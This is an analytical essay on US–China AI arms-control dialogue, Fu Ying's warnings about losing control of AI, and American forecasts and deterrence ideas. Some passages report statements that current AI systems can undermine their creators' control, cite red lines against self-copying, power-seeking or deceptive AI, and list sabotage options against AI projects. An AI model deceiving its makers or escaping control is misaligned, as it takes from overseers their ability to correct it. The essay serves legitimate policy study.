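The most familiar criterion is risk, the probability of an event multiplied by the seriousness of its effects. An accident that has a one-in-ten chance of happening each year and would kill 50 people has an expected toll of 5 deaths a year. One that has a one-in-a-thousand chance and would kill 20,000 has an expected toll of 20, so it ranks higher. But if its true chance is one in ten thousand, its expected toll is only 2 and it ranks lower. Sisson points out that there is no accepted way to estimate such probabilities for AI-powered crises.

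Governments could instead count the scenarios in which each type of system might cause a crisis, although they cannot foresee every scenario. Or they could rank systems by how soon armies will be able to use them, although predictions about technology go out of date. Sisson sees no reason to trust one method more than the others, and she lets states decide whether to factor expected harm to civilians into any of them.

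The choice would affect what negotiators discussed first. AI for surveillance would rank high by number of scenarios and by readiness, because it supplies information to almost everything else armies do and they already use it. AI in nuclear command would rank first by potential harm. The two governments would therefore have to make a political decision about whether to focus on preventing the accidents that seem most likely or those that would be worst. Sun suggests a mix, starting with systems close to deployment while monitoring the rest, because a technology that looks immature may suddenly come into use.

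Sun also wants armies to keep logs of AI errors and to vary the human role with the task. He writes that people should stay closely involved in nuclear command and lethal targeting, but that some surveillance and logistics systems could gradually run without them because their decisions do not directly kill anyone. The night exercise example shows the weakness of that argument, since the surveillance system's mistake killed eight people when another system acted on it. Sun's rule would be safer if it also kept a person between the surveillance system and any weapon it can alert. He is more convincing when he warns that the human role in many supposedly supervised systems is "often reduced to formal approval or symbolic oversight".

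### What each side could check

In his reply to Sisson, Kahl explains why agreement on priorities would not be enough. Arms control works best when inspectors can tell military technology from civilian technology. AI makes this hard because the same software, such as a tool for finding weaknesses in computer networks, may run on both military and civilian machines, and because a drone or satellite that carries AI looks just like one that doesn't. Close inspection might show the difference, but it could also reveal a weapon's weak points to the rival most likely to exploit them.

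Kahl therefore proposes eight "no-regrets" measures, which would be worth taking even without full verification. The table gives a rough judgment of how much of each measure the other side could check for itself.

| Kahl's measure | What the other side could check | What it would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A shared classification of failures and incidents | The agreed text | That each army reports its own failures honestly |
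| Shared definitions of dangerous actions, such as accidental destruction | The agreed text | That each government applies the definitions fairly in a crisis |
| An exchange of testing principles and paperwork, without computer code | Whether the documents are complete and make sense | That the army tests its weapons as the documents describe |
| Notice of peacetime exercises with drone swarms and other AI-enabled systems, and a report on safety lessons afterwards | Whether a large exercise took place where and when the notice said | How far AI controlled the drones, and whether the report left anything out |
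| Standard procedures for making contact when an AI-enabled system has unintended effects | Whether the other side called, and how soon | Its explanation of the cause |
| A promise not to fake official messages, with agreed ways to verify text and voice | Whether a message passes the agreed test | That nobody has stolen or broken the test |
| Human authorisation for any use of weapons in peacetime encounters | Whether a weapon fired | Who or what decided to fire it |
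| A promise not to use AI to interfere with nuclear command systems | An intrusion, if its victim finds it | That there are no hidden intrusions |

The notice of exercises is the easiest to check, because satellites can detect a fleet. It resembles the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, counts among the steps the United States and the Soviet Union took to avoid miscalculation. That agreement governed how warships and aircraft behaved near each other, so a captain could see a violation from the bridge. In the example, notice of the night exercise might have led the neighbour's officers to doubt the alarm.

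The last two measures in the table are both almost impossible to verify, but a promise to give up hidden access to the rival's nuclear command system requires far more trust than a promise to keep a person in charge of drones. Neither government wants a drone to start a war on its own during a routine interception, so each has a selfish reason to keep a person in charge, whereas a military planner might regard hidden access as a great advantage in wartime.

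Participants in the talks that Shanahan joined worked on the related problem of what should happen after an accident. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that neither China nor the United States would let the other lead an investigation into its military. So the group drafted standards for each country to follow in its own investigation, and wanted the military involved to keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault. The other country could at least watch for that type of aircraft or ship to return to service, even if it could not see what the engineers had changed.

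Sun asks for some of the same things as Kahl, including notice of new deployments and technical checks in crisis channels that would help tell a malfunction from an attack. In his 2026 essay for Xiao and colleagues, however, he advises the two countries to build on the principles they have already agreed on "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". He expects little openness about nuclear weapons in the near term and calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Several of Kahl's measures would require the kind of military talks that Sun now wants to postpone.

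### Whether trust has to come first

Xiao Qian doubts that particular measures can do much while the two countries suspect each other so deeply. In her reply to Sisson, she describes their rivalry in AI as a security dilemma, a concept she takes from the American political scientist John Herz, who proposed it in 1950. She thinks all the conditions for one are present. No international body has authority over AI. Americans saw China's industrial plans and growing military power as a challenge to their leadership and responded with export controls and limits on investment. China saw these restrictions as an attempt to contain it. Neither country feels safer, although both acted in the name of security.

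She concludes that "rebuilding basic mutual trust is the only viable path forward". She writes that both governments should stop describing the competition as a struggle for survival, agree on which areas are too sensitive for cooperation, and then stop adding more. Outside those areas, they could exchange safety principles and good practice and help poorer countries use AI.

The idea of a security dilemma fits this history best where each side misreads the other's defensive steps as aggressive. But export controls keep some technology from China whatever Washington's motive, so a better explanation of American intentions would not remove China's complaint. Xiao's evidence is also uneven, since she names several American policies that alarm Beijing but no Chinese military AI project that might alarm Washington.

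Even within the joint text, the two Chinese authors use "red lines" differently. Xiao means subjects on which the two countries cannot cooperate, while Sun means military uses of AI that both countries should give up. A summit communiqué that promised to "respect red lines" could mean either.

Qi Haotian of Peking University, who worked on the Chinese glossary, disagrees with the diagnosis. In his essay for Xiao and colleagues, he argues that military AI is "not simply a 'security dilemma'" because each country hopes the technology will shift the balance in its favour, not merely protect its present position. Xiao's view implies that reassurance could slow the competition, since each side would relax once it understood the other. But if Qi is right, the two could understand each other perfectly and still compete, because each would know that the other wants an advantage.

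Qi's account fits better with how American participants describe the talks. R. David Edelman said on the Brookings podcast that the dialogue rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust. On this view, two governments that distrust each other can still agree on how to handle an accident, because neither wants one to become a war. The teams kept meeting for 14 rounds, even though relations between their governments were often bad, which supports Edelman's view. But talking risks little, and both governments would find it much harder to accept a measure that exposed military secrets, even if it served their mutual interest.

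### A hotline for anomalies

Qi makes the most specific Chinese proposal, a communication channel for accidents and other anomalies that involve AI. He deliberately limits its purpose to establishing whether a dangerous anomaly "is real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading". A spoofed anomaly is a faked one, created for example by feeding false signals to a radar. The people using the channel would not try to settle the crisis or decide who was to blame.

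Qi suggests a minimal template with five kinds of information. After the missile launch in the earlier example, the neighbour's message might contain the following:

- Time window: 02:10 to 02:25.
- Affected sector: the air-defence network on the northern coast.
- Preliminary confidence in attribution: moderate confidence that the country's own software was at fault, low confidence that an intruder caused the launch.
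- Signs of spoofing: two radar tracks that no other sensor recorded.
- Steps to contain the spread: one battery shut down and three others switched to manual control.

A duty officer could fill in such a form within minutes, long before anyone could write a full report. Because the form contains so little, a government can use it to admit that something odd happened at 02:10 without accepting blame.

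Dong Ting uses Cold War history to argue for quick contact. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, she writes, one message from Khrushchev to Kennedy took almost twelve hours to receive and decode. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link the following June and used it during three later wars. The link settled none of their basic disputes, but she thinks it more than once gave leaders a few hours to avoid an irreversible decision. She wants a similar pause for faked videos, so that the United States and China would consult for a few hours before either responded in public.

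The other side could check parts of Qi's message by comparing the time window with its own records and watching whether the first battery's radar stopped transmitting. It could not easily check the sender's confidence or the signs of spoofing. A government that had attacked on purpose could send the same message to gain time, so the other side would have to rely more on what it could observe than on the sender's claims.

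Sending an honest message is also risky, because the sender in the example has just told a rival which part of its coast has weaker defences. This is the same conflict between openness and security that Kahl describes. Qi's "affected sector" could be vaguer, but a vaguer message would be harder to check. Before an accident, the two countries would have to agree on the level of detail and on who may send the message. If a Chinese officer had to wait for approval from several ranks above, the form could arrive after the other country had already responded.

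## How do Fu Ying and other retired Chinese officials describe the danger of advanced AI?

Fu mainly fears that China and the United States will use advanced AI against each other and end up unable to control it. In her essays she says little about how a machine might escape human control, and she doesn't predict when it might happen. But in 2024 and 2025 she signed three international statements that are more specific and much more alarming.

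### From weapons to AI in general

Fu's April 2019 paper in Chinese was about AI and international relations as a whole, a subject she took up as early as she took up weapons. In February 2020, CISS published a research report on the same subject without naming an author, and it may be a version of her paper. The report is about how AI could alter the balance of power between states and the norms they follow. Both could change a great deal even if humans kept control of every machine.

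In November 2019 Fu told the New Economy Forum in Beijing that superintelligence was still far off, although AI already outperformed people at a quickly growing number of narrow tasks. The danger she described was political. She said China and the United States had to decide whether to face the technology together or as enemies before they could plan for it. She recalled that Washington and Moscow learned to restrain themselves only after several crises, some of which could have destroyed humanity, and asked whether it would take a bigger crisis this time.

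She also raised a problem that governments would face even if they had good relations. Legislators usually wait for society to reach a consensus before they write rules, but an AI product needs rules as soon as people start using it. China responded by encouraging the industry and issuing general guidelines, including eight principles that it planned to try out in 20 pilot zones by 2023. One of the eight was "security and controllability". Her other examples were about privacy, such as new rules on children's personal data.

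Fu thinks the militarisation of AI is all but inevitable, but she presents loss of control as something people can probably avoid if the leading countries cooperate.

### What Fu told Kissinger

In February 2025, Fu recounted a conversation she had with Henry Kissinger in Beijing in 2019. Kissinger said he was worried about AI safety and asked for the Chinese view. Fu recalled answering that people should be able to keep AI under control if the United States and China worked with the rest of humanity. But if countries remained at odds and used advanced AI against each other, she said, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand".

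Her texts differ on where this happened. In the *South China Morning Post*, she wrote that Kissinger and Eric Schmidt were attending the China Development Forum, a conference normally held in March, and joined a discussion of AI safety. CISS's published record of her Paris remarks mentions only an "AI safety roundtable in Beijing". In *Horizons*, Fu describes a discussion with the same two men at the New Economy Forum in November and says Kissinger had asked to join the session on AI.

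The November panel certainly took place. CISS gives the date, the hour, the venue at Yanqi Lake outside Beijing and the moderator, the American writer Walter Isaacson. All three accounts probably refer to that panel, which would mean the newspaper essay names the wrong conference. But the sentence about machines does not appear in Fu's notes for the panel, in the essay she published from them a month later or in her *Horizons* account of the discussion. She may have said it after her prepared remarks or at a separate meeting. The evidence that she said it in 2019 is her own recollection more than five years later.

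The 2019 text has a milder ending, in which "both will suffer" and progress in AI slows down if the two countries stop working together, but the machines do not win. If Fu also made the stronger remark that year, she was already thinking about loss of control when she still considered superintelligence remote. Otherwise the idea may have come to her later, as AI improved.

Fu also sounds more confident in CISS's English text than in the Chinese one. In the English text, she says that with cooperation "we'll find a way to keep AI under control". The Chinese text, Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), leaves open the possibility that cooperation fails. There she says that people working together should have a chance of controlling the machines, and that confrontation would probably raise the odds of the machines winning.

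### Three levels of concern

Fu told the Kissinger story at an event held by the Tony Blair Institute during the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Her fellow panellists included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*. When asked how people in China see the risks of AI, she said they mostly think about them on two levels, and then suggested a third.

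The first level is the use of AI in fields such as finance, medicine and city management. For example, a bank's software might unfairly refuse loans to everyone in one district. This would harm people, but a regulator could find the bank and order it to stop. Fu said that China had built its AI rules on its experience of regulating the internet, and that companies specialising in AI safety had formed to meet the demand.

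The second level is the future risk from the technology itself, for which her evidence is thinner. She mentioned China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which calls for a system to test and grade AI risks, and the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed at a summit in Britain that year. She also cited a Chinese-led resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted in July 2024 with the support of more than 140 countries. But that resolution is about helping countries build their AI capacity, which does little to stop an advanced system from escaping control.

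The moderator also asked why China had no AI safety institute like Britain's. Fu replied that a network set up with government support did the equivalent job and allowed more organisations to take part and share what they knew. She did not say whether any of these organisations could test a company's most advanced model before release or stop the release if the model failed.

When discussing this second level, Fu says in both CISS versions that China pays close attention to discussions of AGI risks. In the *South China Morning Post*, the phrase became "the risks of generative AI", which means systems that produce text or pictures. An editor may simply have expanded the abbreviation wrongly, but the change replaced her only explicit reference to AGI with a reference to a technology that millions of people were already using.

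Her third level is geopolitical interference. Fu blames American efforts to block China's technological progress for poisoning the atmosphere. She imagines a chart on which innovation rises exponentially while relations between the two countries decline, until the lines cross. In the Chinese text, relations fluctuate rather than decline. The crossing itself has no meaning because the lines measure different things, but her underlying point is reasonable. AI is advancing quickly while the two governments with the most influence over it are finding it harder to work together.

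Fu argues that the two countries' strengths complement each other. American companies lead in what she calls the virtual world, where they have the money to develop the most advanced models. China leads in the real world, where its factories and huge market let it use AI widely. In Paris she called combining these strengths the best path to the "safe and responsible application of AI". She had made a similar comparison in 2019, between American chips and universities and China's large number of users, but then she was mostly arguing that both economies would gain.

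She doesn't explain why it would be safer. One possible reason is that engineers find many faults only when people use a system, so a model running in thousands of Chinese factories would reveal problems that never appeared in a California laboratory. But the partnership would also put a powerful model into those factories before anyone knew about its faults.

### The disagreement with Bengio over open models

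Fu and Bengio disagreed in Paris about open-source AI, meaning models that a developer publishes for anyone to download, run and change. Chinese companies mostly favour this approach. Fu argued that it helps people find and fix security holes sooner, and that it fits a Chinese belief in developing AI for people's benefit. She was more worried about some large companies' models, which outsiders cannot examine. By her account, Bengio objected that bad actors could misuse open models, but accepted that openness makes problems easier to find.

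The Chinese text from Tsinghua CISS, unlike the English, says that Fu defends open source "at the present stage", which leaves her free to change her mind as models become more powerful. It also says that the opaque models belong to large companies in "some countries", so she is criticising other countries' industries as well as the practice of keeping models closed.

Her argument works well for ordinary programs. If a student finds a flaw in an open program that hospitals use to schedule operations, the developer can publish a fix and the hospitals will install it. But a criminal who has downloaded a powerful model can keep the old copy, remove its safeguards and run it on a private computer where the developer cannot see it.

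Bengio's side of the argument gained support in April 2026, when he and other scientists signed a declaration in London on AI-enabled attacks. According to the text published by Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026), they consider the safeguards inside today's models "fragile and routinely bypassed", especially in open-weight models, whose trained numerical settings anyone can download. They also point out that nobody can take back such a release. Two of the signatories, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, hold senior posts at Fu's university, so the disagreement is not simply between China and the West.

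The London signatories want developers to test the most capable open models before release, delay release if necessary, and keep the most dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data. They do not ask governments to ban open models. They also want governments to build their own capacity to test advanced models. This would partly address Fu's complaint about secretive companies, because a government laboratory can examine a closed model without the company publishing it.

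The strength of Fu's case for openness depends largely on how dangerous the model is. Her case is strong for a weak model, because even the worst misuse does limited damage. But if a model could help a stranger shut down a city's water supply, a single misuse might outweigh many repairs.

### What Fu takes from Kissinger's book

Fu wrote about advanced AI at greater length in an essay on *The Age of AI*, the 2021 book by Kissinger, Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, a dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The essay appeared in CIRSD's *Horizons Autumn 2025 / Issue No. 32* (2025), but parts of it seem older. Fu introduces a May 2023 meeting between the US government and technology companies with the words "more recently", and describes Europe as still working on its AI law, which took effect in 2024. So when she complains about "the sitting U.S. administration", she could mean either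 Joe Biden's or Donald Trump's.

Fu accepts most of what the three authors say about the technology. Earlier inventions extended something familiar, as film did with photography and the telephone with conversation. AI takes over tasks that required human thought, and it can reach a correct answer without showing how. Fu cites AI that discovered new antibiotics, some with previously unknown structures. Patients would welcome such a drug, but she and the authors worry about a society that relies more and more on conclusions it cannot follow.

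Her moral argument is that AI "does not reflect, fear, or forgive", whereas people who have lived through a war can come to reject war. She illustrates this with two examples from the book, the duel of Hector and Achilles in the *Iliad* and Picasso's *Guernica*. A machine follows its rules and optimizes for the best result, so she thinks it is dangerous to let one take risks that call for human judgment.

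This argument applies as much to a mediocre system as to a superintelligent one, so it is useful now. But it proves less than she suggests, because a lift that stops when its cable slips is safe without feeling fear, and people who remember one war have started others. Her argument is more persuasive for decisions whose risks nobody can list in advance, such as whether to answer a missile launch that may be an accident, because engineers cannot write safety rules for situations nobody has imagined.

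Fu adopts the two main fears that Kissinger and his co-authors have about AI in war, that it will make cyber and nuclear weapons more destructive and easier to obtain, and that it will begin to influence strategic decisions in ways people cannot follow. Kissinger and his co-authors want an agreed framework even more sophisticated than nuclear arms control. As a start, they recommend talks to give the United States and China a shared vocabulary and a better idea of each other's red lines. They also believe that nobody can or should halt AI development, and Fu does not object.

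She complains that the book draws on Western philosophy and history while paying little attention to developing countries, and that it raises more questions than it answers. Both criticisms are fair, but her essay does little to fill these gaps. She discusses no Asian philosopher and no case from a poorer country, and instead lists Chinese government initiatives, regulations and technical standards.

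The paper asked both countries to avoid a technological war, but Fu blames the United States. She says that a US commission on AI and security produced a plan in 2021 to stop other nations from gaining an advantage, and that Washington has kept restricting Chinese technology and shown little interest in discussing AI governance with Beijing. She concludes that Kissinger's proposals "do not reflect the U.S. government's actual position". Yet she also counts "bilateral dialogues" with the United States among China's achievements, which is hard to reconcile with her complaint that Washington will not talk. She finds no fault with Chinese policy in *Horizons*, although in 2019 she had admitted that Beijing could explain itself better.

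### The statements Fu signed

Since 2023, Chinese and Western scientists have met five times in a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, started it. Fu did not sign the group's first statement, agreed near Oxford, but she signed the next three, in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares the dialogues to the Pugwash Conferences, which Fu had also taken as a model in 2020. He puts his hopes in the "ethical weight" of disinterested scientists who know the technology from the inside. Fu is not one of these scientists, but she brings knowledge of governments.

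At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the group proposed red lines, or limits that no developer should cross. According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), they wanted to prohibit the development of AI that can copy or improve itself without human involvement, seek power or deceive its creators. They also wanted to prohibit systems that enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. A program able to copy itself to a rented server without anyone's approval would cross one of these lines even if it did no harm.

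Unlike Fu's proposals for military AI, these limits apply to what laboratories build in peacetime, regardless of relations between governments. For the systems they cover, they also conflict with the idea that nobody should halt the technology. Fu could reply that stopping a few dangerous kinds of AI is not the same as stopping AI, but she does not discuss the point in her essays. FAR.AI, whose Safe AI Forum project co-hosted the meeting, reports that senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the scientists presented the red lines to them the next day. This is the organisers' impression, and expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything.

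The Venice statement of September 2024 gives a timeline for advanced AI, which Fu's essays do not. Its signatories wrote that AI matching and surpassing human intelligence is "likely to be developed in the coming decades" and that many experts expect it "imminently". They warned that loss of control or malicious use of such AI could be catastrophic "for all of humanity", and that these risks could arrive at any time. Five years earlier, Fu had told her audience that everyone knew superintelligence was far away.

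Her signature does not necessarily mean that she now expects AGI soon. The statement covers a wide range of dates and calls for states to prepare "regardless of their development timescale", so an official who thinks that AGI is thirty years off could sign it alongside a scientist who expects it in three.

The remedies, which Gardels reproduces in full, are also more demanding than anything in her essays. Governments would set up an international body to make sure that every country registers advanced models and has "tripwires" that trigger action when a model becomes too capable. Developers would have to show their own government that a system will not cross the red lines. A model would reach an early-warning threshold well before it could cross one. If the red line were helping people to build a biological weapon, for example, the threshold might be the ability to guide a trained biologist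 through part of the work. Once a model passed the threshold, its developer would have to submit a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the chance of harm is low, and governments could require independent experts to approve it before training continued.

The Venice group also wanted funds for independent research on safety and verification, eventually amounting to a third of all spending on AI research and development. Some of the money would pay for ways to check whether other countries keep their promises, such as outside audits, software records and devices on AI chips. Fu signed this plan to make inspection possible, though in *Horizons* she repeats Kissinger's warning that AI is very hard to inspect.

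As part of that plan, the signatories suggest that countries could enforce the rules by making market access depend on compliance. This is surprising from Fu, a critic of American technology restrictions. She might say that penalties under shared rules differ from penalties that one government imposes on a rival. That distinction is sound, but it means she does not object to trade restrictions as such.

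By July 2025, when the group met in Shanghai, the scientists were concerned about systems that already existed. They stated that some current AI systems are able and inclined to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked developers to test and monitor models before and after release, and again called for red lines, this time ones that an international body could verify. Fu's *Horizons* essay, published that autumn, mentions that Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who joined the Shanghai meeting, fears AI might come to control people. But she does not mention the dialogues or AI that deceives its makers.

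The most likely reason is that she was writing for a different purpose. The statements are collective texts about a technical danger, while in her essays she writes as a former diplomat explaining China's position to foreign readers. She may sincerely believe what she says in both. Still, the essays are better evidence of what worries her most, because she wrote them herself, whereas she signed the statements with dozens of others. In the essays, her main worry is rivalry between governments.

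The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists Yao, Bengio, Zhang and Russell among the signatories. Whether Fu signed is unconfirmed, so the declaration's forecasts can't be attributed to her. The boldest forecast is that people or groups "with minimal capacity" would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states by April 2027. The signatories thought some damage was already likely because preparation had lagged. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly and listed loss of control among the broader risks ahead.

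Fu worries about two powerful states using AI against each other, while the London signatories worry about a criminal gang or a lone individual using it to attack a hospital or a power grid in either country. Good relations between Washington and Beijing would not remove that second danger, but the danger gives both governments a reason to cooperate even if they still distrust each other. The declaration assigns the United States and China a particular responsibility to do so.

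### Testing the argument

Fu has never laid out her argument step by step, but her essays and speeches add up to four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI may become capable enough for people to lose control of it.
2. No country can prevent this alone, because none can monopolise the technology.
3. Countries that use advanced AI against each other make loss of control more likely.
4. American policy is the main obstacle to cooperation.
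5. So the United States should stop trying to hold China back and work with it on AI safety.

The first premise is easier to defend now than in 2019. The London signatories describe systems that do weeks of an expert team's coding work in hours, and that can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system. These abilities would help an AI system that had escaped control stay free, but they do not show that one will escape. The Shanghai statement comes closer to showing this because it concerns systems that work against the people trying to control them. Fu's essays add little evidence beyond Hinton's opinion.

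Fu supports the second premise with the long record of joint research. In 2019 she cited more than 4,000 AI papers that Chinese and American researchers wrote together over five years. In *Horizons* she added that the two countries produced more joint AI papers than any other pair between 2010 and 2021. This shows that ideas cross borders, but one country could still build far better systems from the same ideas, and Fu says that American companies lead at the frontier. The premise does not require the two countries to be equally capable, because if a second country can build a dangerous system at all, the first cannot make itself safe just by controlling its own.

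The third premise is central to her case, but she does not explain how it would happen. Suppose that each country uses software to defend its power grid against cyberattacks, and that one lets the software strike back within seconds, without human approval. The other has to do the same or lose every exchange. After a year, neither dares to switch its system off, because the grid would be defenceless while it was down. The machines would then have the upper hand without any rebellion or intent on their part.

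Armies also have a selfish reason to resist this, since generals don't want weapons they can't control. And people could lose control of AI without any hostility between states, for instance if a company rushed out a system it did not understand. Rivalry probably raises the risk, as Fu says, but better relations between governments would not remove the other causes.

Her own Cold War example also weakens her suggestion that poor relations make cooperation hopeless, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on restraint while they were still enemies.

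Fu's fourth premise, that American restrictions on Chinese technology are the main obstacle, is the least well supported. To show this, she would have to compare the restrictions with China's own actions, but the only Chinese actions she lists are examples of what she considers responsible conduct. The restrictions are real and understandably make Chinese experts less willing to share information, but a reader can accept her first three premises and still blame both governments.

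Even if all four were true, the conclusion would not quite follow. Throughout the Cold War, the United States restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet Union and still signed arms agreements with it. Washington could likewise keep its controls on chips and exchange warnings about dangerous AI systems with Beijing. Fu would need to show that China will not or cannot cooperate on safety while the controls last. In 2019 she warned only that decoupling would push China to find other partners or develop its own solutions.

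### Retired officers

Retired Chinese officers take a more military view of the rivalry. When the BBC interviewed one of them, Zhou Bo, about China's armed forces, it listed AI, missiles and nuclear weapons among the advances that alarm Western observers. In the answers that CISS quotes, Zhou instead calls a stronger navy "critically important" and describes American provocation in China's waters as the most outstanding problem. He says Western fears are unfounded because China will keep its basic policies even if it becomes much stronger.

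That promise about intentions might reassure someone who fears a Chinese attack, but it does not address the danger Fu described to Kissinger, in which the machines gain the upper hand whatever either government intended.

Xu Weidi and Zhang Ling, the retired senior colonels who helped write the Chinese team's glossary, worked on a narrower problem than Fu did. Negotiators could use the glossary's definitions more readily than her general warning about machines. Because the glossary is a joint work, readers cannot tell from it whether either officer shares her fears about AI beyond the battlefield.

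## How do American former officials describe the same stakes?

American former officials mostly describe AI as a contest with China in which the United States must stay ahead, and some expect AGI, or something close to it, within a few years. Those are separate claims. The imminence claim is that AGI or something like it will arrive so soon that governments must plan for it now. The dominance claim is that the country that leads in advanced AI will gain a lasting and perhaps decisive advantage. Someone who expects an American AGI in 2028 and a Chinese copy in 2029 accepts the first claim and rejects the second, while someone who thinks AGI is decades away could still accept the second.

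In early 2025, prominent American writers made both claims together. By 2026, some of the best-known former officials had stopped treating AI as a race with a finish line, though they still wanted the United States to lead.

### Buchanan's forecast

Ben Buchanan was special adviser on AI in Joe Biden's White House. In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, a 4 March 2025 episode of the New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show, he predicted "extraordinarily capable AI systems" within a couple of years, quite likely during Donald Trump's second term. He dislikes the term AGI, which he takes to mean a system that can do almost any mental task a person can. He was not sure that AI would reach that level in the next four years, but he expected something like it, with systems that worked across many fields and outdid people in some of them. Klein put AGI two to three years away.

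Buchanan based his forecast on trend lines he had followed in the White House, where he had no company's interests to serve, but he did not go through the data. That autumn, in *The AI Grand Bargain*, Buchanan and Collins (2025) disclosed that Buchanan advises AI companies, including Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. His later writing is therefore less independent than the position he described in March.

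Klein asked why it mattered whether the United States got there before China. Buchanan gave the example of spying, where better AI would help a country break into foreign networks and sort through what it found there. American satellites already take far more pictures than analysts can look at, so software that picked out the important ones would be a real advantage. He said he would not want to live in a world where China had such abilities in cyber attack and defence and the United States did not.

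This is a fairly mild version of the dominance claim. An intelligence advantage can win battles but does not by itself let one country dictate to another, and Buchanan did not say the leader would stay ahead permanently.

Buchanan also wanted a lead because it would give the United States time to work on safety and coordination, possibly including coordination with China. He expected export controls on advanced chips to create that time by slowing China down. Klein objected that cutting a rival off from the central technology of the age was antagonistic and might make China compete harder. Buchanan, whose academic research was on the security dilemma, accepted that Beijing probably saw the controls that way to some degree. He did not regret them, and pointed out that he had also flown to Geneva to discuss AI safety with Chinese officials.

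The plan's weakness is that a lead makes anyone safer only if the leader slows down at some point to use it. Buchanan did not say what should trigger that decision, and by then the decision belonged to an administration that he agreed had a different attitude to risk. Klein complained that people who predict the most transformative technology in history give vague answers when he asks what to do about it. Buchanan replied that a person can see a technology coming without having a 14-point plan for 2027, and that chip controls were a good early step under almost any plan.

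In *The AI Grand Bargain*, he and Tantum Collins, a former National Security Council official, wrote less about when powerful AI would arrive than about how the United States could lose its lead. They cited Anthropic's estimate that American AI would need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, and noted that China had installed more than 90 gigawatts of clean capacity in some months. They also worried about immigration policy, because 70 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States were born abroad. They feared the country would invent AI but fail to put it to military use, as Britain and France invented the tank and then suffered when Germany mastered it first.

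In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk podcast recorded in late 2025, Buchanan also discussed how America could win at the AI frontier and still lose a war.

### Pottinger and the four-year window

Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, made a much stronger claim with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, two weeks before Trump returned to office. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, a *Wall Street Journal* article of 6 January, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be "smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most fields of science and engineering". They meant systems that could use a computer as a person does and complete tasks that take people months or years, such as designing a weapon or curing a disease.

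They concluded from this that the first nations to build such AI would gain a strategic advantage. If the United States failed, another country, most likely China, could overtake it economically and militarily. They thought the next four years would matter most because gains in AI "will likely compound on one another".

If American AI doubled the speed of American research while weaker Chinese AI sped up Chinese research by half, then after a year the Americans would have done two years' work and the Chinese eighteen months' worth. The gap would have grown by six months, and the better American models could then widen it further.

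Amodei and Pottinger wanted to protect the lead by restricting China's access to chips. They cited the head of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, who said the restrictions would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West in high-end chip manufacturing. They also wanted to stop Chinese companies from using shell companies to rent or build data centres abroad. Countries where this might happen would get American chips only if they met security standards and promised not to help Chinese AI efforts.

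Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers, so the controls he recommends would also hold back his rivals. That doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a reason to check it carefully. A more serious problem is that the article doesn't discuss losing control of AI or talks with Beijing. Buchanan wanted a lead partly so that the United States could be careful without falling behind, whereas Amodei and Pottinger wanted one so that democracies could set the rules.

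The forecast has held up better than the strategy. Its date is still a year away, but the coding abilities that the London signatories described in April 2026 already suggest progress toward what it predicted. The American lead over China, however, appears to have shrunk. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) says that the gap between the two countries' best models fell from an estimated 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its chip controls, and points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years.

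Supporters of the controls answer that China might have caught up completely without them, and that a similar model is more useful to a country that can run more copies of it. Colin Kahl, the former Pentagon official who leads the American side of the Brookings dialogue, estimated in Foreign Affairs that American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 per cent. If both had equally good AI engineers, the Americans could run seven times as many. But this supports a claim about how many copies each side can run, while the article argued that the gap would grow.

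### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Two months later, Eric Schmidt co-wrote an argument against trying to win outright. Schmidt, who joined Fu's panel in 2019, had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body created by Congress. Fu later criticised the commission's 2021 plan. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept that a country with sole possession of superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the Spanish conquerors were to the Aztecs, but they do not think its rivals would let it reach that point.

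They argue against a proposal from another congressional body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, for a Manhattan Project to build AI. They imagine Beijing seeing satellite images of a vast data centre in the American desert. China would be in danger if the Americans lost control of what they built there, and at their mercy if they kept control. Either way, China would have a reason to sabotage the project before it was finished, and the United States would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese one.

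They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state that wants to stop a rival's project has several options, each more dangerous than the last:

1. Spy on the developers by breaking into their phones and office messages.
2. Secretly spoil the work, for example by getting an insider to tamper with the training data.
3. Openly attack the data centre's cooling system or power supply with a cyberattack.
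4. Bomb the data centre or its power plant.
5. Threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

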